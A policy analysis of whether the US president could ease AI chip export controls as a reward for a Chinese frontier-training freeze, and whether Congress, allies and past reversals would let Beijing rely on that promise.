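Any plan to reward China with chips for complying with a freeze assumes that Washington can ease its export controls on schedule and will keep them eased. The president could currently ease most of the controls without Congress, and he or a successor could reimpose them the same way. Congress is close to taking back part of that power.

### Who can ease the controls

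The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade. As Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Congress has passed some of that power to the president through a series of laws on goods with both civilian and military uses. The current one, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises the president to control exports of such goods, and the Commerce Department writes the rules and issues the licences. The act sets no performance threshold for AI chips. The department set the thresholds by regulation, so it can change them the same way.

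It can also change them quickly. The act exempts export rules from most of the law that requires other agencies to publish a proposal and consider comments before a rule takes effect. The November rule on remote access took effect three days after its announcement. Licences normally last four years, but the department may suspend or revoke one without notice.

A president could therefore grant most of the relief in exchange for a freeze without a vote in Congress. He could have the department review applications for Blackwell chips case by case, as it began to do for the H200 in January 2026. He could exempt data centres from the remote access rule, or tell the officials who manage the Entity List to remove a company. The next president could reverse these steps just as easily.

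Even within one administration, Beijing can't be sure who decides. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions reported differences over chip exports between Bessent, who has done much of the talking with Beijing, and Lutnick, whose department writes the rules. Senators wanted to question them together. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that in early December the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December.

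### What Congress would take back

In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act would have limited chip sales by making chipmakers serve American customers first, but negotiators dropped it after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

Its supporters came back in 2026 with more votes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the new defence bill. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Scott then opened a hearing with Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and has since returned to the job. Huang told the senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

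None of the bills had become law by early December. The table shows where each stood and how it would affect an offer of relief.

| Bill | Status | Effect on relief |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | In the planned defence bill | Blocks Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restricts remote access |
| Chip Security Act | In the planned defence bill | Blocks no sales, but requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
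| MATCH Act | In the planned defence bill, but may slip to 2027 | Blocks relief on key chipmaking equipment and restricts servicing |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026; awaiting the Senate | Blocks nothing itself, but lets the Commerce Department control rented compute as it controls exports |
| SAFE Chips Act | Proposed, but not among the three bills attached | Blocks any easing of the existing chip limits for 30 months |

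The most important bill for chips is the AI OVERWATCH Act. If Trump signed it at the end of December, its ban on Blackwell sales would last until at least the middle of 2028, so he could not offer near-frontier chips for a freeze until about half a year before he leaves office. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January had no waiver for those chips. It also fixed its technical thresholds for at least two years after the administration sent Congress a strategy on AI, which would rule out a sliding threshold for that period.

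For the H200 and similar chips, the bill copies the procedure that Congress has used for large arms sales since 1976. The department would notify Congress of a proposed licence, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a joint resolution against it. The president could veto the resolution, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to block the licence. Khawam counts about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, none of which stopped a sale. A determined president could therefore still deliver H200s. A single four-year licence might cover all eight quarterly tranches in the earlier example, which would give Congress only one chance to object.

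Congress influences arms sales more through an informal custom than through its formal vote. The State Department consults the relevant committees before formally notifying Congress of a sale, and it generally does not send the notice while a committee's chair or senior opposition member has a "hold" on the sale. If the same custom developed for chips, one senator could delay a delivery that China had earned under the deal.

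The January version would also have cancelled existing licences for the chips it covers. It is unclear whether that clause survived the negotiations, but its inclusion shows that Congress could undo a president's easing of export controls even while he is in office.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the president more discretion. The Commerce Department based its November rule on chip exports to foreign data centres because existing law covers the export of goods more clearly than the sale of computing time. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) notes that foreigners' use of chips inside the United States raises harder legal questions. The act would give the department a clearer basis for restricting such use. Washington could then impose restrictions and later offer to lift them.

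The Chip Security Act would make a chips-for-freeze deal easier to police, since inspectors would know where American chips were supposed to be.

Beijing would probably value relief from equipment controls most, but the MATCH Act would tighten those controls. Current rules bar many machines only from particular Chinese factories. The act would extend controls on the most important machines to all of China, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which recommended it in a 2026 report. The committee also backed a SCALE Act that would tie limits on chip sales to what China can make itself, much as Phillips-Robins and Tan propose.

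The White House has not been consistent about these bills. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, replied "Correct" to a post calling the AI OVERWATCH Act an assault on the president's authority. Senator Jim Banks, the act's Republican sponsor, presents it as writing Trump's own restrictions into law (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Trump could veto the defence bill, but when he vetoed an earlier one in December 2020, Congress overrode him within ten days.

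The Democrats' victory in the November midterms is unlikely to change the direction of policy, because both parties support tighter controls. The Senate version of AI OVERWATCH began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill. One of them, Elizabeth Warren, backs all three bills in the defence package. But any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, including the Remote Access Security Act, will have to be reintroduced. Trump will also find it harder to have a provision quietly removed, as he did with the GAIN AI Act, and he would need Democratic votes for any relief that required legislation.

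### What Washington needs from its allies

Washington can usually stop an ally's company from selling chips or chipmaking machines to China, because those products contain American technology, but it has much less power to make the company sell them.

If Washington lifted all its restrictions on chipmaking equipment, Chinese factories would still need machines that require Dutch and Japanese export licences. Washington could, on its own, let the main American suppliers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, sell more machines to China. But a factory also needs lithography machines, and China depends mainly on ASML for those. The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, at Washington's urging, and requires licences for the more advanced of the older deep ultraviolet machines. Japan has its own licensing rules for Tokyo Electron and other suppliers.

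The Dutch government might readily agree on older machines. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, and the government rejects the MATCH Act as interference in Dutch export policy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington in the second week of December to argue against the bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego also thought the bill too broad and expected it might not be included in this year's defence bill.

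A government that insists on deciding its own exports could also refuse to approve sales of extreme ultraviolet machines under a bargain it did not help negotiate. If China broke the freeze, Washington would need the same governments to restore their controls. After the United States issued its equipment rules in October 2022, Japan took nine months to bring its own into force and the Netherlands took almost eleven. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American rules before Washington acted alone. A delay of either length would let Chinese factories receive more equipment after a breach.

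TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so easing controls on finished chips would also depend on Taiwanese production. This is a minor concern for the H200, which TSMC already makes for Nvidia. Taiwan's cooperation would matter much more if Washington offered to let Chinese designers use TSMC's factories again. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list in June 2025, and TSMC has faced a possible US penalty of $1 billion over the dies it made for Huawei. Taiwan's government and TSMC would both want firm assurances before TSMC accepted orders from Chinese designers.

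A supplier may have nothing to sell even where the law allows a sale. The House committee reported that all three major makers of high-bandwidth memory had warned that demand in 2026 exceeded supply. Nvidia also stopped shipping H200s to China while it still had licences for them. Washington can promise to permit exports, but to promise 100,000 chips a quarter it would also need a contract with Nvidia, and perhaps a government guarantee behind it.

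### Whether Beijing could rely on it

Since April 2025 Washington has restricted the H20 and released it about three months later, widened the Entity List and suspended the change after about six weeks, and opened sales of the H200 and then restricted rented compute. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, argue that each reversal makes the United States less credible as a supplier and speeds up China's search for substitutes. They add that the government's 25% share of H200 revenue has no basis in statute, which gives opponents of those sales another argument.

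American allies have had a similar experience. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026) says that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. This weakens the case for offering China access to an American model instead of chips, since China could hardly expect better treatment than allies such as Britain.

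Washington has a better record on explicit exchanges. It suspended the affiliates rule for a year in return for rare earths, kept the suspension in place for the full year, and then extended it. The promise that Beijing accuses it of breaking in November was an unwritten understanding about future restrictions, and the two governments may never have agreed on what it covered. A written concession with a date and a matching Chinese obligation would therefore be more credible than the recent reversals suggest.

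But a year is short compared with most proposals for a freeze. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-five chance that Washington withdraws relief for reasons unrelated to China's conduct, such as an election or a spy scandal. The promise has a 64% chance (0.8²) of surviving a two-year pause and an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of surviving a ten-year freeze. If the yearly risk were one in twenty, the chances would be 90% and 60%. These risks are invented, but they show why Beijing might accept an ordinary licence in exchange for a pause but want a much firmer commitment for a lasting freeze.

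A treaty would be firmer in some ways. It needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so Beijing would know that many members of both parties had accepted the terms. A later president could still leave it without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump did with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. But both treaties required six months' notice, far more than Chinese firms got of the November rule.

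A statute could bind a president more tightly. Congress could order the Commerce Department to approve specified exports unless the president certified that China had broken the freeze. A later government would need a new law to end the relief for any other reason. But presidents have many other powers over trade. In 2000 Congress gave China permanent access to normal American tariff rates. That law was still in force in 2018 when Trump imposed large tariffs on Chinese goods under a different statute. A law on chips would also have to limit the use of the Entity List and sanctions, or a president could use them to block the same exports.

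Congress is also far more likely to legislate against relief than for it. It has overruled a president on technology for China before. In 1998, after the Clinton administration made it easier to export commercial satellites, Congress reclassified them as defence goods and moved them to the stricter State Department system. When it relaxed that law in the defence bill for 2013, it kept the ban on exports to China. A law guaranteeing chips would need the support of House members who voted 369 to 22 to control rented compute.

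Beijing may get better protection from its own ability to retaliate. If Washington withdrew relief without cause, China could restrict rare earths or resume frontier training. The rare earth threat would probably weaken over time, and resuming training would end the freeze. In the meantime, both threats would give a president a reason to keep the promise, one that no American court or Congress could supply. They would not protect China from Congress, which passed the satellite law against the administration's policy and might pass a similar one on chips.

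### How limits could help a negotiator

Congress's restrictions could also make a bargain easier to strike. Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain from having tied hands, because the other side knows that pressing for more is pointless. If the law barred Blackwell sales, Beijing could not hope to get them by withholding minerals or waiting for Nvidia to persuade the president. A freeze might then be the only Chinese offer large enough to change votes in Congress. This would remove one of the main weaknesses in Washington's position, that it has often eased controls for much less.

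The tactic works only if the law still allows a deal. The political scientist Robert Putnam warned in 1988 that tighter limits at home improve a negotiator's terms but also make it more likely that no deal is reached. Under a ban without a waiver, an American negotiator could not offer the banned chips until the ban expired. The arms export law bans weapons sales to state sponsors of terrorism but lets the president waive the ban when he finds a sale essential to national security and notifies Congress. A similar clause in the AI OVERWATCH Act could allow Blackwell sales once inspectors had confirmed that China was observing a freeze.

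Such a clause would also make the offer more believable, since Congress would have approved the exchange in advance. The 30-day review would be much weaker evidence of support, because a sale could go ahead even if most of Congress opposed it. Beijing would have to expect those members to try again to block sales in the next defence bill.
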